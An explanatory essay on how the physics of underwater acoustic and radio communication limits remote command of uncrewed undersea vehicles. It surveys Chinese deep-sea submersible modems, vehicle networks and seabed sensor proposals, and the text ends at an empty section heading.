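# How the limits of underwater communication push Chinese undersea vehicles toward autonomy

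## Why a submerged vehicle is hard to command

An uncrewed undersea vehicle (UUV) is a submersible with no crew aboard. Some UUVs receive power and orders from a ship through a cable. Others run untethered on their own batteries. Engineers usually call these autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), even when they only follow a route set before launch. Scientists use them to map the seabed and sample the water, and navies use them to look for mines and submarines. China builds vehicles for both purposes. *Underwater acoustics* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, describes the Haiyi glider and the Qianlong series of deep-sea survey vehicles. In 2025 China also displayed much larger military vehicles.

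The pilot of an aerial drone can watch through its camera and steer it by radio, but this does not work under the sea because seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves. *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025) gives radio a range of a few metres at about 10 kilohertz (kHz, thousands of cycles per second). Wi-Fi reaches only about 10 centimetres, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*, an article for hydrographic surveyors. Much lower radio frequencies go deeper but carry hardly any data. Blue-green light travels farther than most radio, but only to around 100 metres, and less in murky water. Sound is the usual carrier over longer distances.

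### What sound costs

Sound can travel tens or even hundreds of kilometres through the sea, but only at about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio in air. A message therefore takes about 33 seconds to cover 50 km. Better acoustic modems, the devices that turn data into sound and back, cannot shorten this delay, which engineers call latency.

The data rate, meaning the number of bits a link delivers per second, suffers for a different reason. Seawater turns sound into heat, and it does this far more readily at high frequencies. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Underwater acoustic communication and the general performance evaluation criteria*, use an empirical formula that Thorp published in 1967. It gives the loss α, in decibels per kilometre, for a frequency f in kilohertz:

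$$\alpha(f) = \frac{0.11f^2}{1+f^2} + \frac{44f^2}{4100+f^2} + 2.75\times10^{-4}f^2 + 0.003$$

Each 10 decibels of loss cuts a signal's power to a tenth. At 1 kHz the formula gives a loss of about 0.07 decibels per kilometre, so a signal that travels 50 km loses about 3.5 decibels, a little over half its power. At 10 kHz the loss is about 1.2 decibels per kilometre, or 59 decibels over the same distance, which leaves roughly one part in 900,000 of the power. The sound also weakens as it spreads over a larger area, by perhaps another 70 decibels at 50 km whatever the frequency.

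Lowering the frequency helps only up to a point, because the sea is noisier at low frequencies. Noise sets the lower limit of the usable band and absorption sets the upper limit, and the band narrows as distance grows. Li and colleagues put the bandwidth at about 10 kHz for a 10 km link and about 1 kHz for a 100 km link. Simple, robust modems achieve less than one bit per second per hertz of bandwidth, and more delicate ones achieve somewhat more. A 100 km link therefore delivers roughly a thousand bits per second in good conditions.

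Sound often bounces off the surface and the seabed, so the receiver picks up the same signal several times. Huang and colleagues give 10 milliseconds as a common spread between the first arrival and the echoes, and 50 to 100 milliseconds in some cases. At a thousand symbols per second, a 10-millisecond echo makes each symbol overlap the next ten. The modem can wait after every symbol for the echoes to die away, but this is slow. It can also estimate the echoes and subtract them, but their pattern may stay the same for only about a tenth of a second.

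Motion also distorts the signal, compressing it when sender and receiver approach each other and stretching it when they separate. The size of the distortion is the ratio of their relative speed to the speed of sound, which is one in a thousand for a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second. For a car or an aircraft using radio, which travels at the speed of light, the ratio is less than one in a million.

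The range of an acoustic signal also changes with conditions in the sea. Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly, which in summer usually means downwards, away from the warm surface. In *Adaptable Underwater Networks*, a paper led from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Hamilton, Holdcroft and colleagues (2020) simulated one modem signal in the North Sea in both seasons. Its range in July was 1 to 1.8 km, depending on the depths of the sender and receiver, and in January it was longer in most cases. Li and colleagues note that tides, bubble clouds, passing ships or rain can also cut a link at sea for tens of minutes, or even hours.

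### The range-rate limit

Engineers often summarize the limits of underwater acoustic communication as range multiplied by data rate. Kilfoyle and Baggeroer reviewed the field's progress since 1982 in *The state of the art in underwater acoustic telemetry* (2000). *6G无处不在* ("6G everywhere"), a Chinese article on undersea networks, credits them with the rule that this product is about 40 kilometre-kilobits per second (km·kbit/s), which allows 4 kbit/s at 10 km or 800 bit/s at 50 km.

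The bandwidth figures above may explain why the rule works. Ten kilohertz at 10 km and one kilohertz at 100 km both come to 100 kilometre-kilohertz, so a modem that carries a fixed number of bits per hertz will have a roughly constant product of range and data rate. But the rule describes what systems had achieved by about 2000, not a law of physics, and better modems have since beaten it. *6G无处不在* puts the newer figure at 100 to 200.

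The highest products come from links that run straight up and down, where there is little echo. JAMSTEC's *Successful real-time Transmission of Sonar Images via High-speed Acoustic Communication* (2026), a release from Japan's marine research agency, describes dives in the Japan Trench in November 2025. A vehicle about 7 km down sent sonar images live to the ship above at up to 58 kbit/s. The images were reduced in size but still showed metal structures standing 2 to 5 metres above the seabed. The limit of about 100 metres that Hydro International's article gave for live sonar images no longer holds.

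| Link | Range | Data rate | Product (km·kbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb from about 2000 | any | – | 40 |
| Deep-water trial off California | 200 km | 1 kbit/s | 200 |
| Trial along the deep-sea sound channel | 600 km | 0.4 kbit/s | 240 |
| Very long-range deep-sea trial | 1,000 km | 0.1 kbit/s | 100 |
| JAMSTEC survey vehicle to the ship above | about 7 km | 58 kbit/s | about 400 |

None of these cases involved a vehicle manoeuvring in shallow water far from its base. The long-range trials relied on a layer in the deep ocean that traps sound and carries it a long way with little loss. The South China Sea has a deep basin, but the Yellow Sea and most of the East China Sea are shallow shelf, where echoes from the surface and seabed are worst.

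Published estimates of the data rate over a 50 km horizontal link differ by more than a factor of ten. Hydro International gives a few hundred bits per second over tens of kilometres. Huang and colleagues, drawing on published experiments, put the maximum at 2 kbit/s for ranges from 30 to 1,000 km. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists about 10 kbit/s for ranges from 5 to 100 km. That last figure is hard to believe at 100 km, where it implies a range-rate product of 1,000 km·kbit/s. A rate of 800 bit/s at 50 km seems a fair working assumption, and 100 bit/s a fair guess for poor conditions.

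### A vehicle 50 kilometres away

Suppose a vehicle 50 km from its commander detects what might be a submarine and sends back 20 kilobytes of sonar data, about the size of a thumbnail picture. Sending those 160,000 bits takes 200 seconds at 800 bit/s and about 27 minutes at 100 bit/s.

Travel time adds another 67 seconds, about 33 for the last bit to reach the commander and the same for the reply to return, even if the commander decides instantly. A submarine moving at 5 metres per second, roughly 10 knots, covers 1 km while the vehicle sends the data at the faster rate and 8 km at the slower one, and the data is even older by the time an order arrives.

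A better modem would help only up to a point. At 2 kbit/s, the ceiling Huang and colleagues give, the file takes 80 seconds to send. Above about 2.4 kbit/s, sending it takes less time than the sound's 67-second round trip, which no modem can shorten.

Most underwater modems cannot receive while they transmit, as Li and colleagues point out. For the 200 seconds or 27 minutes that the transfer takes, the vehicle cannot hear its commander. Someone who recognises a fishing boat in the first few kilobytes cannot interrupt. The vehicle could send the file in pieces and listen between them, but the whole transfer would then take longer.

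### Which decisions fall to the vehicle

"Autonomy" covers very different kinds of decisions, and the communication link affects some more than others. It helps to consider them in order, from the most routine to the most serious.

Steering is the lowest level of control. A correction sent from 50 km away would reach the vehicle at least 67 seconds after the event that prompted it, so the vehicle has to hold its own course and depth. Hydro International compares the problem to driving a rover on Mars. The vehicle also has to avoid obstacles on its own. At 2 metres per second, it would travel more than 130 metres before it could get a reply from that distance, and would hit a rock that its sonar had found 100 metres ahead.

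A submerged vehicle must also navigate for itself, since satellite positioning relies on radio signals that do not reach it. It estimates its position from its own speed and heading, and the error grows as it travels. Even a low-bandwidth link can greatly reduce this error. In a trial in Loch Ness in January 2019, Hamilton and colleagues had a small vehicle run a square course 5 metres down while it exchanged short messages with two other vehicles at the surface. It calculated its distance from each by timing the exchange. When it surfaced, its estimated position was off by about 7 metres. Recomputing the same run without those distances gave an error of about 87 metres.

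Replanning, which means changing the route or task partway, is where people begin to have a real choice about how much to leave to the vehicle. The Japanese link was meant to let researchers on the ship redirect the vehicle during its dive. Even when a link fails, the vehicle does not have to improvise. According to Hamilton and colleagues, vehicles that hunt mines or submarines usually carry a preset rule to abort after a fixed time without contact and go to a safe point where contact can resume. Aborting takes time and may waste the mission.

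Identifying a target is harder, whether on board or elsewhere. The raw recording is too big to send quickly, so operators must either trust the vehicle's classification or wait. Yang and colleagues report that neural networks are now the most accurate method on public collections of ship noise, but that they generalise poorly and are hard to interpret. They add that labelled recordings of real targets are scarce because their owners guard them. A network that does well on the public collections may therefore do much worse on a submarine that was not in its training data.

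The limits of underwater communication require a vehicle to steer itself, since it would otherwise be lost, but they don't require it to fire, since a vehicle that holds fire has only missed an opportunity. If a navy wants a vehicle to attack where no message can reach it, the navy has to leave the final decision to the vehicle, but that need follows from the navy's choice of mission. Firing is then a delegated decision, one that people have chosen in advance to leave to the vehicle. This differs from onboard autonomy, which is the vehicle's ability to sense, decide and act without outside instructions.

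Military writers describe a person's role in such decisions by their position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one can approve or stop the action in time. The human "supervisor with veto power" in Hydro International's article is on the loop.

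The difference between having a person in the loop and having one on the loop may seem small over a good link, but it determines what a vehicle does when a bad acoustic link drops. With a person in the loop, the vehicle needs approval, so it does nothing. With a person on the loop, it needs only the absence of a veto, so it goes ahead, and the person is now out of the loop without anyone having decided that. Even with the link up, a vehicle 50 km away would have to announce its intention and wait at least 67 seconds for the round trip, plus however long the person takes to think, to give them a chance to veto.

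### Do poor links force autonomy?

The usual argument is that an operator cannot see what the vehicle sees or correct it in time, so the vehicle must interpret its own sensor data and act on them. Hydro International similarly writes that the restriction on what the vehicle can send "places a requirement on the level of autonomy".

The argument that poor communication requires autonomy is plainly right for steering and obstacle avoidance. It is weaker for higher-level decisions, because a poor link rules out remote control but doesn't settle how much the vehicle should decide for itself. According to the same article, opponents of autonomy argue that since nobody can drive the vehicle from afar, it should follow a fixed plan and not adapt at all.

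The demand for autonomy may come partly from the missions people want underwater vehicles to carry out, as well as from conditions at sea. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a review mostly by researchers in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, calls autonomy a "foundational requirement" for underwater robots because of longer missions, larger areas and less human supervision. It lists slow and patchy communication as one of several difficulties that the robot must cope with, along with currents, poor visibility and limited energy.

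Onboard autonomy can also reduce the need for communication. Hamilton and colleagues write that in mine hunting, a vehicle that runs target recognition on board needs to send far less data. If the vehicle at 50 km sends only a 32-byte report of a suspected target's identity, position and course, the 256 bits take a third of a second to transmit at 800 bit/s and under three seconds at 100 bit/s. This eliminates the 27-minute transmission, but the 67-second round-trip delay remains. Operators must also accept the risk that the recognition is wrong, according to Hamilton and colleagues.

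The paper also describes a scheme from earlier research on environmental monitoring that goes further. The robot and the control centre share a prediction of what the robot will measure. While the measurements match, the robot sends only confirmations that it has reached its checkpoints. When it detects something unexpected, it sends a priority message, and people at the control centre decide whether to change the mission. The added capability on board reduces how much the robot has to transmit.

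An autonomous vehicle can also predict from temperature and depth where sound will carry, and move there before it transmits. Or it can act as what Hamilton and colleagues call a data mule, carrying the data and transferring them at close range over a fast optical link. At 2 metres per second, a vehicle needs almost seven hours to travel 50 km. An 800 bit/s acoustic link would send about 2.5 megabytes in that time, so carrying the data is faster for anything much larger.

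It is hard to tell from the outside why a submerged vehicle is silent. It may be out of communication range, or it may have nothing unexpected to report. It may also be avoiding detection, since a network that hunts submarines can need to keep its own noise down. A navy that invests in onboard processing will depend less on its communication links and may see less reason to improve them.

Hamilton and colleagues still regard communication as critical if operators are to trust autonomous vehicles, and their example of submarine hunting suggests why. Real detections are rare, and most of the traffic is either housekeeping or false alarms. The network has to carry the false alarms or filter them out. Filtering on the vehicle saves bandwidth, but if the filter discards a real detection, nobody ashore will learn of the mistake until the vehicle returns, and then only if it kept its recordings.

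## Acoustic networks built by Chinese institutes

The best-documented Chinese acoustic links connect crewed deep-sea submersibles with the ships above them. These links operate in easier conditions than an armed vehicle would face, because the sound travels almost vertically through deep water and the ship stays nearby. The engineers have published what they sent and how often transmission failed. Much less is public about horizontal links, and even less about groups of vehicles that share one.

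### Four ways to reach Jiaolong

The crewed submersible Jiaolong dived to about 7,000 metres in the Mariana Trench in 2012. The Institute of Acoustics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing developed its communication system. *Signal processing in underwater acoustic communication system for manned deep submersible "Jiaolong"* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2012) describes four ways the system sends information. The fastest carries images at 5 to 15 kbit/s, so a picture takes 7 or 14 seconds. Another carries text, instructions and sensor readings at 300 bit/s, and the slowest carries only instructions, at 16 bit/s. The fourth carries speech, shifted to a higher frequency.

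The fastest mode sends data about 900 times as fast as the slowest. Carrying both still makes sense because a slow signal can get through when noise or echoes ruin a fast one. At 16 bit/s, a 32-byte contact report takes 16 seconds, and a simple order such as "return to the ship" would take only a second or two.

### Tones, phases and parallel carriers

Before a modem transmits a message, it adds extra bits so that the receiver can correct errors. *The Acoustic System of the Fendouzhe HOV* (2021) compares the codes used on Jiaolong and on Fendouzhe, a later human-occupied vehicle. It shows that Jiaolong's two slower data modes transmitted at least four bits for every bit of the message.

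The simplest way to send the bits is to play tones. With four possible tones, each stands for two bits, and the receiver only has to judge which is loudest. This works even when the sea distorts the signal badly, but it is slow. Tones lasting 10 milliseconds must be about 100 Hz apart for a receiver to distinguish them, so a 5 kHz band has room for 50. A modem could play one tone from each of twelve groups of four at once, sending 24 bits, then wait 10 milliseconds for the echoes to fade. That gives 1,200 bit/s, or 300 bit/s with an error-correcting code that sends four bits for each bit of data. These are round numbers, not Jiaolong's settings, but they show why tone modes run at hundreds of bits per second.

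Jiaolong's slowest acoustic mode jumps to a new frequency after every tone, so an echo of the previous tone arrives at a frequency the receiver has already left. Fendouzhe's engineers doubled the data each tone carries in this mode by using four possible tones at each jump instead of two.

Phase coding keeps the frequency steady and changes where in its cycle the wave starts. Four starting points carry two bits per symbol, and eight carry three. A 5 kHz band can hold about 5,000 symbols per second, which gives 10 or 15 kbit/s before error-correction coding. The receiver must measure the phase precisely. A 10 kHz wave is only 15 cm long in seawater, so with four starting points, a change of about 2 cm in the path can make the receiver mistake one symbol for another. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in about 12 milliseconds.

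The receiver therefore has to correct for motion continuously while also removing echoes. A program called an equaliser removes the echoes by comparing known test symbols with what arrived. In the newer submersibles, the equaliser and the error-correcting decoder pass results back and forth to improve each other's estimates. These corrections take computing power. Jiang, Yang and colleagues, in *A Low-Complexity Underwater Acoustic Coherent Communication System for Small AUV*, describe the resulting choice for small vehicles between tones, which are easy to decode but waste bandwidth, and phase coding, which is faster but needs these corrections while the vehicle is moving.

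Like Wi-Fi, many modems now use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which splits the band into hundreds of narrow carriers and sends slow phase-coded symbols on all of them in parallel. With 500 carriers spaced 10 Hz apart, each symbol lasts a tenth of a second, and a 20-millisecond pause after it is enough to absorb most echoes. At two bits per carrier, the modem sends 1,000 bits every 120 milliseconds, or about 8 kbit/s before coding.

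Motion is the weak point of this method as well. A vehicle closing at 1.5 metres per second shifts a 10 kHz carrier by 10 Hz, onto the frequency of the neighbouring carrier. Carriers at the top of the band shift more than those at the bottom, so the receiver cannot correct them all by retuning. *水下无线通信装备发展研究* ("Research on the development of underwater wireless communication equipment"; Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to estimate how much the signal has been stretched or compressed and then resample the whole recording to undo it.

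### Down to the Mariana Trench

Jiaolong's support ship lowered a string of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, to keep them away from its own noise. Lowering the string is slow and can be unsafe in rough seas. For the next submersible, Shenhai Yongshi, the Institute of Acoustics fixed the receivers to the ship instead. This raised the noise power in the signal band a hundredfold, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *How Does Manned Submersible Shenhai Yongshi Communicate with Its Mothership Robustly?* (2019). Even so, only 6.13 per cent of 4,680 phase-coded transmissions failed during 28 dives in 2017, which reached depths of up to 4,534 metres. An extra code across several transmissions recovered the lost data, and colour images arrived without errors in under 45 seconds each.

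The next step was communication from full ocean depth. *Design and Trial of the Full-depth High Rate Underwater Acoustic Communication Modem* describes a December 2018 test in the Mariana Trench, in which a modem sent data from 10,500 metres at 6 kbit/s with an overall error rate of one bit in 100,000. The receiver combined slightly different versions of the signal from three hydrophones.

Fendouzhe followed in late 2020, with eight dives below 10,000 metres and a deepest point of 10,909 metres. The Institute of Acoustics again supplied the acoustic equipment, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the crew spoke to an audience from the bottom. The modem sends up to 10 kbit/s and is designed for a range of at least 12 km. Over more than 44 hours below 10,000 metres, the ship correctly received 1,113 of 1,153 packets in the tone mode and 51 of 53 in the frequency-hopping mode. All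 14 packets in the fast phase-coded mode arrived, but a link that lost one packet in six would still deliver 14 in a row about 8 per cent of the time. The Shenhai Yongshi figures are better evidence of what phase coding achieves in regular use.

Orders need lower error rates than pictures do. *Signal processing for high speed underwater acoustic transmission of image* describes a system for sending pictures in the same band that Fendouzhe uses. Its pictures stayed good with fewer than one wrong bit in 1,000, and showed only small specks at one in 100. If errors fell at random, a 256-bit order would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one wrong bit at a rate of one in 1,000, and about 2.5 per cent at one in 10,000. A checksum lets the vehicle detect and ignore a damaged order, but the vehicle must then ask for a repeat, which takes at least another 67 seconds over 50 km.

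### Horizontal links

Military vehicles would mostly need to communicate horizontally, and less has been published about that. Liu and colleagues report that Harbin Engineering University built a spread-spectrum modem, which trades speed for robustness by spreading each bit over a wide band. It reached 100 km horizontally with one wrong bit in 10,000, and they list remote-control commands to uncrewed vehicles among its uses. They also report that Northwestern Polytechnical University sent data at 3 and 4.5 kbit/s without errors over 10.8 km at Danjiangkou, a reservoir in central China.

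Xinhua's *Chinese underwater acoustic communication machine achieves long-distance transmission* (2021) reports that a modem from Zhejiang University sent data at "3.07 KBps (kiloBytes per second)" over 14 km. The unit is probably a mistake for kilobits. The path must have been at least partly horizontal, because no part of the ocean is 14 km deep, and 3.07 kilobytes per second (about 25 kbit/s) is far faster than other Chinese horizontal links achieve at that range. A rate of 3.07 kbit/s fits them well.

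The longest reported range with a published data rate is 105 km, in the South China Sea. Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* wrote that a team from north-western China picked up signals at that distance, at a depth of 200 metres and nearly 200 bit/s.

| Link | Path | Range | Data rate | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiaolong, Institute of Acoustics | vertical | 5 and 7 km class | 10 kbit/s | 1 bit in 1,000 at 5 km; 1 in 10,000 at 7 km |
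| Shenhai Yongshi, Institute of Acoustics | vertical | up to 4.5 km | not given | 6.13% of phase-coded transmissions failed |
| Full-depth modem, 2018 | vertical | 10.5 km | 6 kbit/s | 1 bit in 100,000 |
| Fendouzhe, Institute of Acoustics | vertical | 10.9 km deep; 12.8 km on a slant | up to 10 kbit/s | 40 of 1,153 tone packets lost |
| Wukong uncrewed vehicle, Harbin | steep, Mariana Trench | 15 km | 2 kbit/s | not given |
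| Qiandao Lake image test | horizontal, lake | 5.5 km | 10 kbit/s | "low" |
| Danjiangkou, Northwestern Polytechnical | horizontal, reservoir | 10.8 km | 3 and 4.5 kbit/s | none |
| Zhejiang University modem | horizontal or slanting | 14 km | probably 3.07 kbit/s | unclear |
| Spread-spectrum modem, Harbin | horizontal | 100 km | not given | 1 bit in 10,000 |
| South China Sea link | horizontal | 105 km | nearly 200 bit/s | not given |
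| Explorer 100 group, Shenyang | horizontal, coastal | not given | not given | not given |

Multiplying range by rate gives 55 km·kbit/s for the Qiandao Lake test, 49 for Danjiangkou, 43 for Zhejiang and 21 for the South China Sea. Three are close to the old rule of thumb of 40, and none approaches the 100 to 200 of the best newer systems. Two of the tests took place in fresh water, away from ocean swell and heavy shipping. Chen and Xu (2020) wrote in *人工智能技术在水声通信中的研究进展* ("Research progress on artificial intelligence in underwater acoustic communication"), a review from Xiamen University, that nobody could yet build a modem that met its requirements in every kind of sea, and that large all-weather networks were harder still.

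A sea result from 2025 is in line with the older figures. *The Design and Data Analysis of an Underwater Seismic Wave System* describes a compact modem that can switch between tones, phase coding and parallel carriers, and reports that it reliably delivered 6 kbit/s within 10 km in sea trials, or 60 km·kbit/s.

### Who does the work

Besides the Institute of Acoustics and the universities in Harbin, Xi'an, Hangzhou and Xiamen, Liu and colleagues name the 715th Research Institute of China State Shipbuilding Corporation and several companies. Researchers in Harbin have worked on long range and many kinds of signal, and a Xiamen group on small, fast modems. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *64-QAM Underwater Acoustic Short Video Communication System for Quasi-Real Time Marine Observation*, vary the signal's loudness as well as its phase, which puts six bits in each symbol and lets them send short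 compressed videos at up to 15 kbit/s.

Much of the traceable money comes from national civilian programmes. The National Key Research and Development Program has supported Fendouzhe since 2016. It also paid for work on Shenhai Yongshi, together with the National Natural Science Foundation and an older high-technology programme, and supported *Development and Prospects of Networking Technologies for Autonomous Undersea Vehicles* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of how vehicles work in groups. Despite this civilian funding, the equipment also has military uses, which Liu and colleagues say include harbour surveillance, sending back target information and coordinating groups of underwater vehicles.

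Their review puts China about five years behind the leading countries in turning acoustic modems into mature products. It also says much of the equipment depends on imported sensors and processor chips.

### Taking turns

A link between one submersible and one ship is already a small network, because the modem shares the water with other equipment. Fendouzhe's modem works at almost the same frequencies as the sonar that tracks its position, so the two have to take turns. Every 10 seconds a clock starts a new slot, in which the submersible sends a positioning signal and then its data. Sound takes 8 seconds to cover the system's 12 km design range, so the slot cannot be much shorter.

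The ship sends the submersible its position only once per ten-slot cycle, so the crew learn where they are with a delay of 100 seconds. At one metre per second, the craft moves 100 metres in that time. Even with a ship directly overhead and a crew aboard, it therefore has to navigate for itself, combining the ship's fixes with readings from its own motion sensors and a sonar that measures speed over the seabed.

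Taking turns to transmit gets slower as the number of vehicles grows. Suppose five vehicles within 10 km of each other each send a 32-byte report in turn at 300 bit/s. The report takes 0.85 seconds to send but up to 6.7 seconds to reach the farthest vehicle. If each vehicle waits until everyone has heard the previous report, a full round takes about 38 seconds. The group then sends a total of about 34 bits per second over a link rated at 300. A 6 kbit/s modem would hardly help, since the round would still take about 34 seconds.

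Wi-Fi devices listen first and send when the channel is quiet, so they don't need fixed turns. Under water this often fails, because a vehicle 10 km away may have started sending six seconds ago and its signal would still be on the way. The vehicles could request permission before sending, but at that distance the request and reply would take 13 seconds before any data moved. Schedules that let several signals travel at once, without overlapping at any receiver, waste less time. They work only if each vehicle knows its distance from the others, and those distances keep changing.

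Vehicles that transmit in fixed turns also need synchronized clocks. *Development Status and Key Techniques for Cross-domain Swarm of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Yan and Guan, 2025) reviews ways to correct them. The vehicles exchange time-stamped messages, and each works out how far its clock has drifted. But the messages' travel time varies as the vehicles move and the water changes, so the correction is never exact.

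### Passing messages from node to node

A network can also extend its reach by relaying messages. Each modem, whether on a vehicle, a buoy or the seabed, is a node, and each step between two nodes is a hop. Short hops carry data faster than long ones, so relaying may ease the range-rate limit, but each node has to receive a message before passing it on, which adds delay.

Under the old rule of thumb, a 20-kilobyte file takes 200 seconds to send over a direct 50 km link. Relaying the whole file over five 10 km hops saves no time. Each hop has five times the data rate and takes 40 seconds, so the five hops also take 200 seconds, and the sound spends the same time in the water either way.

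Relaying saves time only if the network cuts the file into pieces and sends several at once along different parts of the chain. Neighbouring hops interfere with each other, so perhaps one hop in three can be active at any moment. The transfer then takes a little over two minutes plus travel time, which is only somewhat better than 200 seconds. Confirming each piece at every hop would reduce the saving. Relaying also lets each node use less power and lets the short hops use ordinary modems.

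An acoustic network takes a lot of equipment. Yu and colleagues describe the US Navy's Deployable Autonomous Distributed System, which took part in a fleet experiment in June 2001. It had 14 fixed nodes. Two carried sensors, two were buoys that linked the network to the surface, and the other ten only relayed messages. Uncrewed vehicles could join as moving nodes.

An acoustic network also needs rules, called routing protocols, for which nodes pass a message on. *Review of Underwater Acoustic Communication and Network Technology* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Harbin Engineering University, compares seven of these protocols.

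One routing protocol draws an imaginary pipe from sender to destination, and only nodes inside the pipe forward the message. This reduces traffic but works badly when nodes are far apart, because the pipe may be empty. A variant draws a new pipe at every hop, which works better in sparse networks but increases traffic and delays. Another protocol needs only a depth gauge, since a node forwards a message if it is closer to the surface than the node that sent it. Nodes near the surface do most of the forwarding and run out of battery first. Flooding, in which many nodes repeat the message, is quick but uses a lot of energy.

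The pipe and depth rules work best with many nodes close together, and they do badly in a thin network, such as a group of three or five vehicles spread over tens of kilometres.

Researchers have turned to machine learning for better routing rules. *Exploration of Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Underwater Acoustic Network Routing* lists methods for networks of 15 to 500 nodes, but those at the top of its table ran only in simulation. It calls for small sea trials and simpler algorithms that can run on nodes with limited power.

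### Explorer 100

The Shenyang Institute of Automation, another institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has built untethered vehicles since the 1990s. *我国深海自主水下机器人的研究现状* ("The state of research on China's deep-sea autonomous underwater robots"), by Li Shuo and colleagues, divides its newer vehicles into the Qianlong family, which surveys seabed resources, and the Explorer family, which mainly does ocean science. Explorer 4500 can dive to 4,500 metres, so the name Explorer 100 suggests a depth limit of about 100 metres.

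According to Yu and colleagues, the institute ran several sea trials in 2019 and 2020 in which a group of Explorer 100 vehicles worked together, linked by sound. In Daya Bay, a shallow bay on the Guangdong coast, such a group measured cold water flowing in from outside and an eddy near a headland. Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in their Xi'an survey, call these the first high-resolution observations of either feature in the bay.

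Neither review gives the number of vehicles, the distance between them, the data rate or the share of messages that got through. A detailed map of the bay shows that the vehicles were in the right places, but very little about the acoustic link, because each vehicle can store its measurements and hand them over after recovery. The messages that had to travel by sound were probably short, such as positions, status reports and perhaps changes of course. How the vehicles use such messages to hold a formation or split up a task is a separate problem of group control.

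Other Chinese projects appear larger but leave similar gaps. From 2017 to 2021, Zhejiang University led a project that built a network of 54 uncrewed vehicles of three types. Yu and colleagues say the network measured ocean eddies and helped to detect underwater targets, but they do not say how many of the vehicles exchanged acoustic messages at the same time. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen led a trial, with researchers from the Shenyang institute, that tested the basic technology for a group of different robots. Tsinghua SIGS, the university's Shenzhen graduate school, called the trial a foundation for a "fully functional" platform that was still to be built. In 2025, Yan and Guan still listed reliable networking over weak links among the unsolved problems for groups of air, surface and underwater vehicles.

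### The Underwater Great Wall

All the links described so far depend on a ship, a buoy or another vehicle within acoustic range. A seabed cable could remove that need in some places. In the mid-2010s, China State Shipbuilding Corporation proposed the "Underwater Great Wall", a network of seabed and underwater sensors mainly for detecting submarines. It is unclear from public sources how much of it exists. The section on fixed seabed surveillance in the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues covers American, Japanese, European and South Korean systems but no Chinese one. This omission is weak evidence either way, since a navy would have good reason to keep such a network out of the literature.

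There is no published range, rate or error figure for a link between this network and a vehicle, so its role as a relay is only a possibility. A fixed surveillance system already has hydrophones, cables and equipment to process and send data. If the hydrophones cover a modem's frequencies, the network could receive reports from a passing vehicle without any new transmitter. To send orders to the vehicle, the nodes would need loudspeakers, because hydrophones only receive sound. An opponent who heard a loudspeaker could locate its node.

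A vehicle 5 km from such a node and 50 km from its commander could send 20 kilobytes of sonar data in 27 seconds at 6 kbit/s, the rate that the 2025 seismic modem reached at sea. Sound takes about 3 seconds to travel each way between the vehicle and the node, and the cable adds almost no delay. The commander's decision could therefore reach the vehicle about 33 seconds after it began to send, plus the time the commander takes to decide. Over a direct 50 km link at 800 bit/s, the same exchange would take almost four and a half minutes.

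Coverage limits where acoustic networks are practical. If each node serves vehicles within a radius of 10 km, covering a square of 100 by 100 km takes about 40 nodes. The whole South China Sea, at roughly 3.5 million square kilometres, would need more than 13,000. Such a network might suit a strait or the approaches to a naval base, but not an open sea.

Slower links would cover far more area. If each node could match the 105 km link that Stephen Chen reported, about 120 nodes would cover the South China Sea in theory, though the shallow parts would need more. At 200 bit/s, a short order takes about a second to send and another 70 seconds to travel 105 km. The 20 kilobytes of sonar data take more than 13 minutes to send. A commander could therefore tell a distant vehicle to hold fire fairly quickly, but would have to wait much longer to see what it had found.

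## Radio: surfacing to report and extremely low frequency broadcasts

Satellites already cover the whole South China Sea without seabed nodes, and one very large radio station on land can too. Their usefulness to a submerged vehicle depends on how quickly their signals fade with depth.

### How deep radio reaches

Because seawater conducts electricity, a radio wave loses the same fraction of its strength with every metre it descends. Engineers measure this by the skin depth, δ, the distance over which the wave's field falls to about 37 per cent (1/e) of its starting strength:

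$$\delta \approx \frac{503}{\sqrt{f\sigma}}\ \text{metres}$$

Here f is the frequency in hertz and σ is the conductivity of the water, about 4 siemens per metre in ordinary seawater. The formula gives a skin depth of 503/√304, or about 29 metres, at 76 Hz and 1.8 metres at 20 kHz. The signal loses 8.7 decibels over each skin depth it travels.

| Frequency | Typical use | Skin depth | Loss over 100 m of seawater |
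|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | geophysical survey | 80 m | 11 dB |
| 76 Hz | former US submarine broadcast | 29 m | 30 dB |
| 210 Hz | proposed Chinese power-line transmitter | 17 m | 50 dB |
| 20 kHz | very low frequency (VLF) naval stations | 1.8 m | 490 dB |

At a depth of 100 metres in seawater, a 76 Hz radio signal retains a thousandth of its power, which a sensitive receiver can detect, while a 20 kHz signal is too weak to use.

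Satellite links mostly work above one gigahertz, where the simple formula is no longer accurate. A fuller calculation gives a skin depth of about a centimetre, so 10 centimetres of water over the antenna weakens the signal by some 70 decibels, and the antenna has to be out of the water. Fast radio works under water over very short distances. Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University sent up to 1 Mbit/s without errors across a tank, but the greatest distance was one metre, according to Liu Xinyu and colleagues' 2024 review of underwater wireless equipment.

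### Gliders that surface to report

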